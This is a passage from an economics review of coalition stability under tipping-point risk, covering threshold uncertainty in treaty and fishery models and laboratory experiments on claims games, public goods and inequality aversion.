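If w is 0.3, the agents tip the system when they act separately, but a coalition of five can prevent tipping. Each member then emits about 0.03 units and each outsider about 0.17. A member's payoff is −3.70. If a member left, the system would tip and its payoff would fall to −5.40, so it stays.

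When agents care less about damage, preventing tipping takes more members, until the coalition needed is too large to be stable. At w = 0.2, preventing tipping takes eight members. If one leaves, tipping still occurs, but that member can emit about 16 times as much as before while the other seven continue to limit their emissions. Its payoff rises from −3.38 to −3.03.

Wagener and de Zeeuw argue that little is lost when coalitions become unstable, because this happens only when tipping does little harm. But under their own payoff function, ordinary free-riding can still cause a large loss. At w = 0.2, tipping would lower each agent's payoff only from −2.50 to −3.00 if all ten cooperated both before and after it. No coalition is stable at this weight, however, and without cooperation each agent ends up with −6.77.

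### Reversing a collapse

A system that has tipped may recover only if agents cut their emissions much further than they needed to prevent tipping. In the same example, total emissions must fall to 0.1, a tenth of the level that would have kept the system safe. The table gives the lowest weight on damage at which agents can prevent tipping and the lowest at which they can reverse it.

| Goal | Worthwhile for all ten together | Possible with a stable coalition | Possible without a coalition |
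|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent tipping | 0.094 | 0.233 (seven members) | 0.377 |
| Reverse tipping | 0.830 | 1.379 (eight members) | 2.131 |

The deeper cut makes free-riding more tempting because an agent that leaves the effort avoids a larger sacrifice. When the weight w is between 0.830 and 1.379, all ten agents would gain by restoring the system together, but the nine or ten members needed would not stay together. Wagener and de Zeeuw call such a collapse "socially irreversible", even though it is physically reversible. At the same weights, the agents would not have needed a coalition to prevent the collapse.

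The pattern also appears in their more realistic model of a lake polluted by phosphorus, where users plan their emissions over time. In one case with ten users, restoring the lake takes a coalition of eight, but once the lake is clean, the users can keep it clean without a coalition.

### An uncertain threshold

So far, every country has known exactly where the threshold is, so cutting slightly too little makes catastrophe certain. If the threshold is uncertain, a slightly smaller cut makes catastrophe only a little more likely. Suppose the threshold for the 20 countries is equally likely to lie anywhere between 550 and 650. To remove all risk, each country must cut 32.5 units. The last unit costs a country 32.5, brings it a benefit of 1 from slower climate change, and lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. The country will make this last cut only if one percent of its loss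 from catastrophe is at least 31.5, which means a loss of at least 3,150.

| Location of the threshold | Loss at which the group gains by removing all risk | Loss at which each country does its part |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 600 | 50 | 420.5 |
| Between 590 and 610 | 55 | 590 |
| Between 550 and 650 | 78 | 3,150 |

Barrett prints 8,703 instead of 590, but his equation for a country's best choice gives 590. With either figure, uncertainty about the threshold hardly changes what the group should do but greatly weakens each country's reason to do it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect on risk-neutral countries, which respond only to the average loss.

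An even spread is a favorable case for coordination because it has an upper limit beyond which the risk is zero. Most distributions have no such limit, and Barrett finds that coordination then usually breaks down, whether or not extreme thresholds are relatively likely. Consistent with this, Wagener and de Zeeuw find that if the range of possible tipping points is narrow enough, agents can still coordinate on staying at its safe end.

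### Smooth uncertainty and two separate levels

Uncertainty can also encourage restraint. Finus, Pintassilgo and Ulph (2014), in *International Environmental Agreements with Uncertainty, Learning and Risk Aversion*, report that in Bramoullé and Treich's 2009 model, countries acting separately cut their emissions as a hedge and cut them further if they are more risk-averse, but the effect on total welfare is ambiguous.

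The contrast with the claims game comes largely from how risk increases with use. In that game, once total claims pass 18, the chance of collapse stays the same up to 24. Suppose instead that the limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 18 and 24, so that each extra unit adds a sixth to the chance of collapse. Three risk-neutral agents will then claim 6 each. An agent that claimed 7 would have a five-in-six chance of receiving it, which is worth 5.83, less than the certain 6. They won't claim 8 each, because collapse would then be certain and any agent could do better by claiming less.

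If the limit is either 18 or 24 with equal probability, the average limit is still 21. But now (8, 8, 8) is an equilibrium as well as (6, 6, 6), because a small cut from a total of 24 doesn't lower the chance of crossing the limit.

Smooth uncertainty restrains three agents much better than ten. Ten risk-neutral agents facing the same even spread would claim about 2.18 each, for a total of 21.8, and the resource would have only a 36 percent chance of surviving. A coalition of eight could restore safety by claiming 6 units between them, but the two outsiders would then claim 6 each. Each coalition member would get 0.75, slightly less than the 0.79 it could expect without a coalition. This agrees with Barrett's result that agents respond to a gradually rising risk, but each counts only its own share of the harm.

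### The Great Fish Pact

In a fishery, the risk of collapse may depend on how many fish remain. *The Rise and Fall of the Great Fish Pact under Endogenous Risk*, by Walker, Weikard and Richter, adds such a risk to Levhari and Mirman's 1980 "Great Fish War" model, in which countries harvest a shared stock that regrows each period. In the paper's main example, the waters can support 10,000 units of fish, and collapse is certain if 100 or fewer remain after the harvest. The chance of survival is 98 percent if 5,000 remain, 90 percent if 1,000 remain and 50 percent if 200 remain.

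Walker and colleagues ask whether any country would leave an agreement that includes all of them. If one leaves, fishing increases and the stock shrinks, and each further reduction adds more to the risk than the last. If the fish grow slowly and countries discount the future heavily, the countries may then catch everything at once, since fish left in the sea might be lost anyway.

The result depends on how the model counts a departing country's earnings. The standard method compares long-run payoffs, as though the fishery moved instantly to its new state. Under this method, a country whose departure would leave no fish would earn nothing by leaving, so it stays. Under some combinations of growth and discount rates, full cooperation is stable for any number of countries. The range of such combinations narrows as countries are added, but stops narrowing at 32 countries.

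This method leaves out the fish that a country that leaves catches while the stock runs down. When Walker and colleagues include them, full cooperation is never stable for more than two countries. Even two will cooperate only if they discount the future lightly and the fish grow slowly enough. The second calculation is more realistic, since a country that leaves keeps those catches. The claims game is closer to the first calculation, because its agents lose even what they took before the collapse.

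Tipping risk can still help countries cooperate in fisheries. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds*, reports that Miller and Nkuiya (2016) studied coalitions in the same basic fishery model. They found that a risk of collapse that depends on the countries' own harvests makes coalitions larger and sometimes makes full cooperation possible.

### Learning where the threshold lies

Users of a resource may learn how much use it can bear by gradually taking more. In Diekert's model, the resource refills completely after each period unless total use exceeds a threshold, in which case it is lost for good. Users know that their present level of use is safe. If they take more and the resource survives, they learn that the new level is safe too, but not how close they came to the threshold.

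Diekert proves that a single user would experiment with taking more than the known safe amount at most once. Reaching a given level in several steps carries the same total risk as reaching it in one, and it delays the benefit. The more the user can already take safely, the smaller the step, because there is less to gain and more to lose. Users who act separately can follow the same pattern, although they usually take too large a step. There is also always an equilibrium in which they exhaust the resource immediately because each expects the others to do so.

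Suppose the three risk-neutral agents know that 18 units are safe and that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 18 and 24, and they value the next period half as much as the present one. As a group, they would do best to stay at 18. Acting separately, they raise their total use to 21 and accept a 50 percent risk of losing the resource, because each gets all of its own increase immediately but bears only a third of the future loss. If the resource survives, they stay at 21.

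If two agents formed a coalition and merely kept to 6 units each, the third would raise its use from 6 to 9, and the risk would be the same as without the coalition. But if all three were patient enough to value the next period at least 0.6 times as much as the present one, they could keep their total use at 18 without an agreement.

The cautious outcome can also withstand some distrust. *Threatening Thresholds* (Diekert 2015), an earlier version of the paper, considers ten risk-averse users who are unsure what the others will do. For a wide range of safe levels, a user does better to be cautious even if it thinks there is a more than 50% chance that all the others will try to exhaust the resource.

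### Risk aversion and learning in coalitions

Diekert's users learn by taking risks. Countries may also learn from science, and researchers have used several coalition models without a tipping point to examine whether such knowledge helps. Finus and colleagues use a pollution game like the one with 15 countries, where the stable coalition is the smallest group whose combined harm from one unit of pollution is at least 1.

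Suppose there are ten countries and the harm to each is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6. If risk-neutral countries must decide before they know which it is, they use the average of 0.4, and three form a coalition. If they find out first, the coalition has five members when the harm is 0.2 and two when it is 0.6. Slightly more countries stop polluting on average, but the average total payoff falls from −21 to −22.5 because fewer countries stop when pollution does more harm.

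Risk aversion changes the comparison, since Finus and colleagues assume that risk-averse countries act as if the expected harm were higher. If they treat it as 0.5, two countries are enough for a stable coalition. The third no longer joins, and the average total payoff without learning falls to −24, so learning now helps. If they treat the harm as 1 or more, each country chooses on its own to stop polluting. Learning then makes the outcome worse, because countries that know the true harm go back to free-riding. Finus and colleagues also find in general that learning can improve agreements when risk aversion is below a certain level but makes them worse above it.

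Greater caution can thus reduce membership. Finus and colleagues report a similar finding by Boucher and Bramoullé from 2010. When cutting emissions makes payoffs less variable, greater uncertainty tends to increase the cuts but may reduce the number of countries that join. In Endres and Ohl's two-country model from 2003, enough risk aversion turns a prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken, and still more turns it into a game where each country wants to cooperate if the other does.

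The size of a stable coalition also depends on whether countries are uncertain about the total benefit of cooperation or about who will receive it. *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2010) starts from a 1998 model by Na and Shin in which three countries will benefit unequally. All three join if they negotiate before knowing which of them will benefit most, but at least one stays out if they already know. Finus and Pintassilgo show that transfers between members can reduce this harmful effect of learning and may even reverse it.

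### Why the models disagree

Four assumptions account for most of the differences between the models.

| Assumption | Free-riding is weaker when | Free-riding is stronger when |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the uncertainty | The threshold is known or lies within a narrow range | The threshold could lie anywhere within a wide range |
| Size of the loss | One departure would cost the leaver more than it saves | The leaver can live with the collapse |
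| Ability to commit | Members commit first and leave outsiders to cover the shortfall | Outsiders can take up what members give up |
| Timing | The leaver gains nothing from the period before the collapse | The leaver keeps what it takes on the way down |

In the claims game, the gap between the two possible limits gives a coalition a definite target but removes any reason for a small cut.

The largest stable coalitions form when the loss is moderate, because each agent then contributes less and the group needs more members. In the tipping game, greater concern about damage reduces the number of members needed, eventually to zero. Similarly, in the claims game, a smaller coalition can pay for safety when the high level is less likely to be available.

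Commitment and timing determine what a member can expect if it leaves. In Barrett's model, the remaining members can make a country that leaves cut more than before, but in the claims game an outsider can claim 8 and let the others pay for safety. In the model by Walker and colleagues, a country that leaves can profit even from a collapse it helps cause, if it catches enough fish first.

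## Experiments on claims made without a coalition

Economists have paid people to play the claims game and several related games to see how often groups take the risk. In every experiment, each person chose a claim or contribution separately. Some groups could talk first or suggest a target, but no subgroup could make a binding agreement to cut its claims while the others stayed out. The results therefore show whether risky play persists when people choose separately, but not whether people free-ride on a coalition that cuts its claims for safety.

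### The claims game with levels of 6 and 12

Bochet and colleagues first ran the claims game in the autumn of 2011 with 138 students at the University of Bern. The safe total was 6 units and the risky total was 12, so an equal share for each of the three players in a group was 2 or 4 units. Each student played ten rounds at a single value of p (1, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3) and joined a new, randomly chosen group each round. Before making their own claims in each round, students estimated how much the other two would claim in total, with a small payment for accuracy.

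Bochet and colleagues classify a group as reaching a safe equilibrium if its claims total exactly the lower level, and a risky equilibrium if they total exactly the higher level, regardless of its members' attitudes to risk. When p was 1, so that 12 units were certain to be available, 75 of 110 groups (68 percent) claimed exactly 12. At p = 0.7, 77 of 120 groups (64 percent) reached a risky equilibrium, and at p = 0.5, 42 of 120 (35 percent) did. No group reached a safe equilibrium at any of these three values. At p = 0.3, 16 of 110 groups (15 percent) reached a safe equilibrium and 10 (9 percent) reached a risky one.

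As the gamble got worse, fewer groups claimed the full 12 units, but few switched to a safe total. At p = 0.3, 84 of the 110 groups reached neither equilibrium. Sixteen of these claimed more than 12 and were certain to get nothing. Nearly all the others claimed a total between 6 and 12, which is as likely to cause a collapse as claiming 12. For example, if two students claim 2 each and the third claims 4, the total is 8 and the resource still survives only 30 percent of the time. The two who claimed 2 have given up half of the 4 units they could have claimed in an equal split of 12, without making anyone safer.

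Individual students showed restraint much more often than groups reached safe outcomes. At p = 0.3, 160 of the 330 claims (48 percent) were for exactly 2 units. If students had made such claims independently at that rate, all three members of a group would have done so only about 11 percent of the time.

Ten rounds of practice helped groups agree on the risky total but not on the safe one. In the last round, every group claimed exactly 12 at p = 1, and three quarters did so at p = 0.7. At p = 0.3, 27 percent of groups were in one of the two equilibria in the first round and 18 percent in the last.

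### The claims game with levels of 18 and 24

For the 2019 article, Bochet and colleagues set the safe total at 18 units and the risky total at 24, so an equal share was 6 or 8 units. They ran the experiment with 108 participants in Bern in 2014 and another 108 at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus in 2018. Participants again played ten rounds in changing groups of three, but met only others from the same block of six. The table shows the results of both experiments, except for the condition without risk.

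| Levels | p | Safe equilibrium | Risky equilibrium | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 12 | 0.3 | 14.5% | 9.1% | 76.4% |
| 6 and 12 | 0.5 | 0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| 6 and 12 | 0.7 | 0% | 64.2% | 35.8% |
| 18 and 24 | 0.3 | 65.0% | 5.0% | 30.0% |
| 18 and 24 | 0.5 | 37.5% | 11.7% | 50.8% |
| 18 and 24 | 0.7 | 10.0% | 18.3% | 71.7% |
| 18 and 24 | 0.9 | 0.8% | 58.3% | 40.9% |
| 18 and 24 | 0.99 | 0% | 79.1% | 20.9% |

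The last column is 100 percent minus the two equilibrium rates. For the second experiment, Bochet and colleagues print 72.7 percent for p = 0.7 and 21.9 percent for p = 0.99, both one percentage point too high. The corrected figures agree with their overall finding that 52.3 percent of groups reached one of the two equilibria.

Safe outcomes were far more common in the second experiment. At p = 0.3, nearly two thirds of groups reached a safe equilibrium, compared with about one in seven in the first experiment. At p = 0.5, more than a third did, compared with none.

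Coordination in the second experiment was worst at p = 0.7, where participants were about equally likely to claim 6 or 8. Bochet and colleagues attribute this to participants having two plausible targets. When p is very low or very high, most people aim at the same total, but in between they have to guess which total the others will choose. Average claims at p = 0.7 also rose towards 8 over the ten rounds, so the 10 percent of groups that reached safety might not have kept doing so. Bochet and colleagues acknowledge that ten rounds may be too few to show where play would settle.

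The number of groups overstates the independent evidence, because the same people played in many of them. The second experiment had six separate blocks of participants at each value of p except p = 0.7, which had twelve. In the first experiment, Bochet and colleagues treated only the first-round results as independent. They ran the p = 0.7 condition in both Bern and Abu Dhabi and found no statistically detectable difference between the two locations.

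### Why the second design produced more safety

The acceptable-cut condition is one possible explanation for the difference. Safety requires a total cut of 6 units in both designs, but risk-neutral agents who start from equal shares have twice as much to protect in the second design, where the levels are 18 and 24. In the first design, each agent claims 4 and would accept a cut of up to 4(1 − p). At p = 0.5, the three together would give up at most 6 units, so no coalition gains. At p = 0.3, each would give up at most 2.8, so two agents fall just short of 6 and only a coalition of all three gains. In the second design, which has the same numbers as the earlier three-agent example, two agents are enough at both values of p.

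Participants could not form coalitions, and in the second design they had stronger individual reasons to hold back. For risk-neutral agents, a safe equilibrium exists up to p = 0.5 in the second design but only up to p = 0.25 in the first. The 0.25 limit rules out a safe equilibrium for such agents at every value of p that Bochet and colleagues used in Bern in 2011. Risk aversion extends these ranges. With square-root utility, for example, safe equilibria exist up to p = 0.5 in the first design.

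In the second design, restraint also requires less trust in the other agents. Suppose each risk-neutral agent considers only two claims, its equal share of the safe total and its equal share of the risky one. With levels of 18 and 24 and p = 0.5, a claim of 8 is worth 4 on average. If each of the other two agents independently claims 8 with probability q, a claim of 6 is worth 3 + 3(1 − q)², which is more than 4 when q is below about 42 percent. With levels of 6 and 12, a claim of 4 is worth 2 and a claim of 2 is worth 1 + (1 − q)², so an agent gains nothing by claiming 2 even if it is certain that the others will too.

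The next table compares both explanations with the results.

| Levels | p | Fewest agents that gain by paying for safety | Highest q at which an agent still holds back | Groups in a safe equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 and 24 | 0.3 | Two | 62% | 65.0% |
| 18 and 24 | 0.5 | Two | 42% | 37.5% |
| 6 and 12 | 0.3 | Three | 35% | 14.5% |
| 18 and 24 | 0.7 | Three | 12% | 10.0% |
| 6 and 12 | 0.5 and 0.7 | No coalition gains | Never holds back | 0% |
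| 18 and 24 | 0.9 and 0.99 | No coalition gains | Never holds back | 0.8% and 0% |

Safety was most common where two agents would gain by paying for it, uncommon where all three would have to pay, and almost absent where no coalition would gain. The amount of doubt an agent can tolerate predicts this order at least as well, without assuming that agents act jointly. Both measures increase when safety is worth more relative to its price, so these data can't be used to tell which one explains the order.

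Other features also changed between the experiments. Participants in the second met the same people more often and earned more for accurate estimates, and some lived in a different country. Bochet and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two pairs of levels, so the levels may not explain the whole difference.

### Beliefs and attitudes to risk

Bochet and colleagues attribute the shortage of safe outcomes in the first experiment mainly to what students expected each other to claim. Students expected the other two to claim more than 6 between them, which would make safety impossible, in 92 percent of cases at p = 0.7, 91 percent at p = 0.5 and 63 percent at p = 0.3. At p = 0.3, students who expected this were 36 percentage points less likely to claim 2.

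Bochet and colleagues call these expectations pessimistic, but they were fairly accurate. The average claim at p = 0.3 was about 3.2, so two students together claimed about 6.4. High claims and high expectations could therefore have sustained each other. The correlation also doesn't show that expectations drove claims, since students who had already decided to gamble may have assumed that others would too.

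In the second experiment, participants claimed about 0.09 units more for each extra unit they expected the other two to claim. This fits better with people moving from 6 to 8 when they expected others to do so than with people claiming whatever they thought was left below 24, because then higher expectations would have gone with lower claims.

Restraint can give way even when the others will probably hold back. Bochet and colleagues illustrate this with players who have square-root utility and choose between claims of 2 and 4 at p = 0.5. By their formula, a player switches to 4 once it thinks that each of the others has more than a 36 percent chance of claiming 4. (They print 23 percent, but the formula gives 36.)

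Attitudes to risk had no detectable effect on play in either experiment. Bochet and colleagues measured them with a standard series of choices between safer and riskier lotteries. Most of the Bern students were moderately risk-averse, but the more risk-averse among them were neither less likely to claim 4 nor more likely to claim 2. In the 2019 article, Bochet and colleagues also found no relation between lottery choices and the type of equilibrium participants aimed for.

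This is consistent with the theory, in which risk-averse agents can also settle at a risky equilibrium. With levels of 6 and 12, a student at the equal risky division claims only 4 and so can't make the required cut of 6 alone, however risk-averse the student is. Risk aversion could matter more if people could cut their claims together, because it raises the amount each would give up.

Participants in the second experiment also chose between a certain 6 and various chances of 12. A player faces this choice in the game if the other two claim 6 each. In each block, the share of participants who preferred the certain 6 closely matched the share of claims that were safe. But p varied across blocks and affects both shares, so the match may be weak evidence about differences between people who faced the same odds.

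### Known and uncertain thresholds

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied a game in which the probability of catastrophe changes evenly with what the group does, unlike in the claims game. Bochet and colleagues' summary reports that coordination broke down dramatically as soon as the threshold became uncertain. This result agrees with Barrett's treaty model.

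The model also predicts that a small amount of uncertainty will do little harm. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction in the laboratory in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that behaviour was highly sensitive to the amount of uncertainty near the dividing line between success and failure.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews this literature and concludes that people contribute less when a threshold is uncertain than when it is known, but more than they would if damage rose gradually.

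Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011) studied a similar problem in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*. They divided 300 students at the University of Magdeburg into fifty groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, students could contribute €0, €2 or €4 to a common account. If the group's total contributions fell short of a threshold, every member lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Before the first and sixth rounds, students could also suggest a nonbinding target for the group.

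Ten groups knew that the threshold was €120, or €20 per person. For the other forty, it could be any multiple of €20 from €0 to €240, and a draw after the last round determined it. Half of these forty groups knew the odds of each value, while the rest did not because the odds depended partly on other students' choices, which they could not see.

| What the group knew | Average total contribution | Lowest and highest totals | Groups that gave at least €120 |
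|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold is €120 | €121.2 | €120 and €126 | 10 of 10 |
| Known odds, with €120 the most likely | €99.4 | €78 and €140 | 2 of 10 |
| Known odds, with all values equally likely | €101.4 | €58 and €122 | 2 of 10 |
| Unknown odds, after 12 students each added one ball to a draw that favoured €120 | €84.0 | €36 and €120 | 1 of 10 |
| Unknown odds, after one student distributed all 50 balls | €83.0 | €26 and €118 | 0 of 10 |

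The total that maximises a group's expected earnings differs between rows. When all values are equally likely, it is €100, and the average group contributed very close to that amount. The problem in that condition was that totals varied widely around the average. When €120 is the most likely value, the best total is €120, and the average group fell about €20 short.

Uncertainty would have reduced earnings even with perfect coordination. A group could expect to earn at most €20 per person when the threshold was known, and at most about €12 when the threshold was uncertain but the odds were known.

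Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that not knowing the odds was especially harmful. Groups that did not know the odds contributed the least on average, but with ten groups per condition, direct comparisons with the known-odds groups found no statistically significant difference at the 5 percent level. There is much stronger evidence that contributions differed between groups with a known threshold and groups with an uncertain one.

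The groups started with similar ambitions, with average first proposals between €120 and €127 in every condition. Groups that knew the threshold made up for low contributions in the first round, but in three of the four uncertain conditions, groups that started low tended to stay low. One group contributed €6 in the first round and €26 in all, while another in the same condition started with €14 and reached €118. Early contributions may have encouraged later ones, but the groups that started well may also have had more willing members from the beginning.

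A subgroup could have paid for everyone in this game. With a known threshold of €120, a student who expects the group to fail keeps €4 of the €40, and so would pay up to €36 to prevent failure. Four students could have contributed €30 each and kept €10, while the other two contributed nothing and kept €40. But there was no way to bind four students to this arrangement, and groups that knew the threshold generally shared the cost fairly evenly.

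Some individuals did free-ride on others' separate contributions. In 11 of the 31 groups that gave at least €12 in the first round, one member gave nothing and the other five made up the difference. None of the 31 groups had two members who gave nothing. Over the whole game, more unequal contributions were associated with lower totals in three of the four uncertain conditions. In a questionnaire afterwards, 31 percent of students said they gave less than planned because others gave little. This suggests that people may not respond to a free rider like the agents in the theory, who pay whenever paying leaves them better off.

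### Talking without commitments

Ahsanuzzaman, Palm-Forster and Suter (2022), in *Experimental evidence of common pool resource use in the presence of uncertainty*, tested whether groups do better when they can talk. They recruited 318 students at the University of Delaware, who claimed tokens from a shared account in groups of six. If a group's total claims exceeded the limit, its members earned nothing for that round.

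Some groups knew that the limit was 100 tokens. For others, it was 50, 100 or 150 with equal probability, and only some of these groups knew the odds. Students played eight rounds with one group and eight with another. In some sessions, they could exchange text messages with their whole group for 90 seconds before each round in one of these two sets.

| Limit | Average claim, no messages | Average claim, messages | Collapses, no messages | Collapses, messages |
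|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 100 | 16.5 | 16.3 | 23% | 5% |
| 50, 100 or 150, known odds | 19.5 | 17.0 | 62% | 45% |
| 50, 100 or 150, unknown odds | 18.2 | 15.3 | 55% | 36% |

When the limit was known, messages barely changed the average claim but nearly eliminated collapses, because the students had mainly needed to agree on a number. Individual claims ranged from 2 to 50 tokens without messages and from 12 to 20 with them. Most claims made with messages were close to 16, the largest whole number that all six students could claim safely.

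When the limit was uncertain, messages made claims lower as well as more uniform. A risk-neutral group earns the most on average by claiming a total of 100 tokens, which still leads to a collapse one third of the time, so collapse rates should be judged against that level. With known odds, messages closed more than half of the gap between the 62 percent collapse rate without messages and that one-third level. The share of groups that claimed more than 100 tokens fell from 73 to 35 percent.

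Selfish, risk-neutral players would not have kept an agreement to claim a total of 100 tokens. If all six claim about 16.7, each can expect 11.1. If one player alone raises its claim to 66.7, the total rises to 150, which is available one third of the time. That player can then expect 22.2. For such players, the only equilibrium with equal claims is 25 each, where each expects 8.3. Students claimed less than this even without messages.

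One possible reason is that each group stayed together for eight rounds, so a student who broke an agreement might have faced higher claims from the others later. Ahsanuzzaman and colleagues think messages worked mainly by making students more certain of what the others would do. The effect did not vary with students' measured attitudes to risk or to unknown odds.

Binding commitments could have allowed a smaller group to cut its claims. If six risk-neutral agents claim 25 each, any five of them could cut their claims to 15 and bring the total from 150 to 100. Each of the five would then expect 10 instead of 8.3, and the sixth would expect 16.7. Four agents could not gain by bringing the total down to 100 on their own. The students' messages went to all six at once and were not binding, so the experiment could not show whether five would have cut their claims while the sixth kept claiming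 25.

### One decision maker or four

A group may fail to protect a resource because its members do not want to protect it, or because they want to but are unwilling to rely on each other. *Sustainability as a dynamic game* (Buechel, Dubois and colleagues, 2025) compares people who manage a resource alone with people who share the decision. The experiment took place online in January 2022 with 282 participants.

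In the Sustainability Game, each player starts with 100 points and decides each period how many to keep and how many to contribute. If average contributions reach half of the points available, every player receives the same number of points again in the next period. If they fall short, the number shrinks in proportion and never recovers. Each period has a 65 percent chance of leading to another. Thirty participants played alone, and 31 groups of four played under the same rules. Another 32 groups of four needed to contribute only a quarter of their points.

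A single player should contribute half of its 100 points. Keeping all 100 earns an extra 50 now but leaves nothing for later, when the player would have earned about 93 more points on average. In a group of four where everyone contributes half, a player that contributes nothing for one period also earns an extra 50 now, but its next allocation falls only from 100 to 75 because the others still contributed. If everyone then goes back to contributing half, the player loses only about 23 points on average.

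If players respond only to the current state of the resource, the only symmetric equilibrium with four players and the higher threshold is for everyone to contribute nothing. In line with this prediction, Buechel and colleagues found that single players met the threshold more often than groups of four and less often contributed nothing.

The prediction was much less accurate about how far cooperation would fall. Across all three conditions, only 7.8 percent of choices were close to zero. Even if all of these came from the groups of four with the higher threshold, they would make up less than 18 percent of choices in that condition. Most people in these groups contributed something, although the model predicted they would contribute nothing.

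The comparison between single players and groups also changes more than the opportunity to free-ride. A single player doesn't have to guess what others will do and can't end up paying for someone who contributes nothing. Buechel and colleagues recognise that these concerns accompany free-riding in a group, but their design does not separate the concerns from free-riding itself.

Lowering the threshold for groups of four from a half to a quarter made full cooperation an equilibrium alongside contributing nothing, because a player who contributed nothing for one period would gain 25 points and lose about 35 later. Cooperation became more common, as Buechel and colleagues had predicted. A higher safe level has a similar effect in the claims game. Groups also met the lower threshold more often, but part of that increase is automatic, since some contributions too small for the higher threshold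 are enough for the lower one.

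## Experiments in which groups can form coalitions

In several laboratory experiments, some members of a group could bind themselves to contribute to a public good, while the others could give nothing and still benefit. These experiments directly test whether people will pay for a benefit that free riders share. None of those described here involves a resource that may collapse, which limits how far their results apply to the claims game.

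### Contributing to a public good and cutting a claim

In a typical public-good experiment, each player starts with some points and can put them into a shared account. Every point in the account gives each player, say, 0.4 points, whether or not that player contributed. A player who contributes one point alone therefore loses 0.6 points. If three players contribute one point each, each of them gets back 1.2 points and gains 0.2. As in the claims game, theory predicts that the smallest profitable coalition will form and everyone else will stay out.

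Each contribution makes the public good larger, so a new member benefits both members and outsiders. In the claims game, only the full cut removes the risk. Once a coalition can make that cut, a new member only takes over part of what the others were giving up, and outsiders gain nothing more.

Outsiders in a public-good game can withhold their own contributions but can't destroy what the coalition provides, while an outsider in the claims game can bring back the risk by raising its claim. Players who form no coalition in a public-good experiment also usually keep at least their starting points, whereas agents at the risky total may lose everything. The experiments can test whether people accept paying for others, but not whether fear of a collapse would make them more willing.

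### Coalitions that players turned down

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, studied 22 groups of four in Amsterdam, each of which stayed together for 20 rounds. In every round, each player received 20 points and decided whether to volunteer for a coalition. The volunteers learned how many had volunteered and then voted, and the coalition formed only if all of them accepted. Members had to contribute all 20 points and share a cost of 2 points, while outsiders could contribute any amount.

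Half of the groups had a return of 0.4 per point, and the other half had 0.65. The table shows what players earn if outsiders contribute nothing. With no coalition and no contributions, everyone keeps 20 points.

| Return | Volunteers | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | Share of such coalitions that volunteers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 | 23.3 | 44 | 23% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 31.5 | No outsiders | 69% |
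| 0.65 | 2 | 25 | 46 | 38% |
| 0.65 | 3 | 38.3 | 59 | 37% |
| 0.65 | 4 | 51.5 | No outsiders | 91% |

If players cared only about their own earnings, they would accept every coalition in the table, and the predicted size is three at a return of 0.4 and two at 0.65. In the experiment, volunteers usually turned down coalitions that left someone out. Coalitions formed in 95 of 220 rounds at the lower return and 132 of 220 at the higher one, and most of these (79 and 90) included all four players. The coalitions that formed were larger than predicted, but groups failed to form one much more often than predicted.

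On average, volunteers thought there was a better than 60 percent chance that all four would volunteer, so the large coalitions were not simply the result of too many people volunteering by mistake. The option to form a coalition also raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 points at the lower return. At the higher return, the increase from 12.4 to 14.1 was not statistically significant.

### How dislike of inequality can block a coalition

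Kosfeld and colleagues explain the rejections with a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. In this model, people dislike earning less than others and, to a lesser extent, earning more. Suppose that s of n players form a coalition and that each outsider earns g more than each member. A member's utility is then

earnings − α · g · (n − s)/(n − 1),

where α measures how much that player dislikes being behind. A player with α = 0 cares only about money. If α is large enough, the player prefers having no coalition to being in one that leaves free riders outside, even though the coalition pays more.

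At a return of 0.4, a member of a three-player coalition gains 3.3 points but ends up 20.7 points behind the outsider. A player rejects the coalition if α is above 0.48. At a return of 0.65, the member gains 18.3 points and the gap is the same, so only a player with α above 2.66 would reject the coalition. (Kosfeld and colleagues print 2.23, which their formula gives for a return of 0.6.) The model therefore predicts many fewer rejections at the higher return, but acceptance of three-player coalitions rose only from 23 to 37 percent.

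Players had other reasons to reject these coalitions. Because groups stayed together, rejecting a coalition that one person had stayed out of could persuade that person to join in the next round. At a return of 0.65, this would bring each of the other three an extra 13.2 points in every later round. Players also lost less by rejecting a coalition than the theory assumes, because people kept contributing voluntarily. In rounds without a coalition, they gave an average of 8.5 points each at the higher return, enough for average earnings of about 33.6. At the lower return they gave 4.2, enough for about 22.5, which is only 0.8 less than a member of a three-player coalition would earn.

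The same dislike of inequality would matter in the claims game. Suppose three risk-neutral agents claim (8, 8, 8) and p = 0.5. Two of them can cut their claims to 5 and gain 1 unit each in expectation, but each then receives 3 units less than the outsider. Averaged over the two other agents, that gap reduces a member's utility to 5 − 1.5α. At the risky total, each agent's utility is 4, with no loss from inequality because all three always receive the same amount. An agent with α above 2/3 would therefore refuse to join, and the group would keep running the risk. The threshold falls to about 0.13 at p = 0.6, where the coalition gains less, and rises to about 1.7 at p = 0.3, where it gains more.

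However, such agents would still accept (6, 6, 6), which treats all three equally. If at least two of the three have α above 2/3 at p = 0.5, every pair contains someone who would refuse to pay for an outsider. An agent that stays out then can't count on the others to pay, so it does better to join. This makes it credible to include a clause that voids the agreement unless all three take part. Dislike of inequality can therefore either keep the group at the risky total or bring everyone into the coalition, depending partly on whether the potential free rider expects the others to refuse.

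### Separating the earnings gap from the number of members needed

In *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation*, McEvoy and Stranlund (2016) tested the inequality explanation in a setting that limited the other motives. They reshuffled players into new groups of ten every round, which made it harder to discipline free riders. Players decided only whether to join a coalition, and a computer then made the contributions. If the coalition failed, players could not contribute voluntarily.

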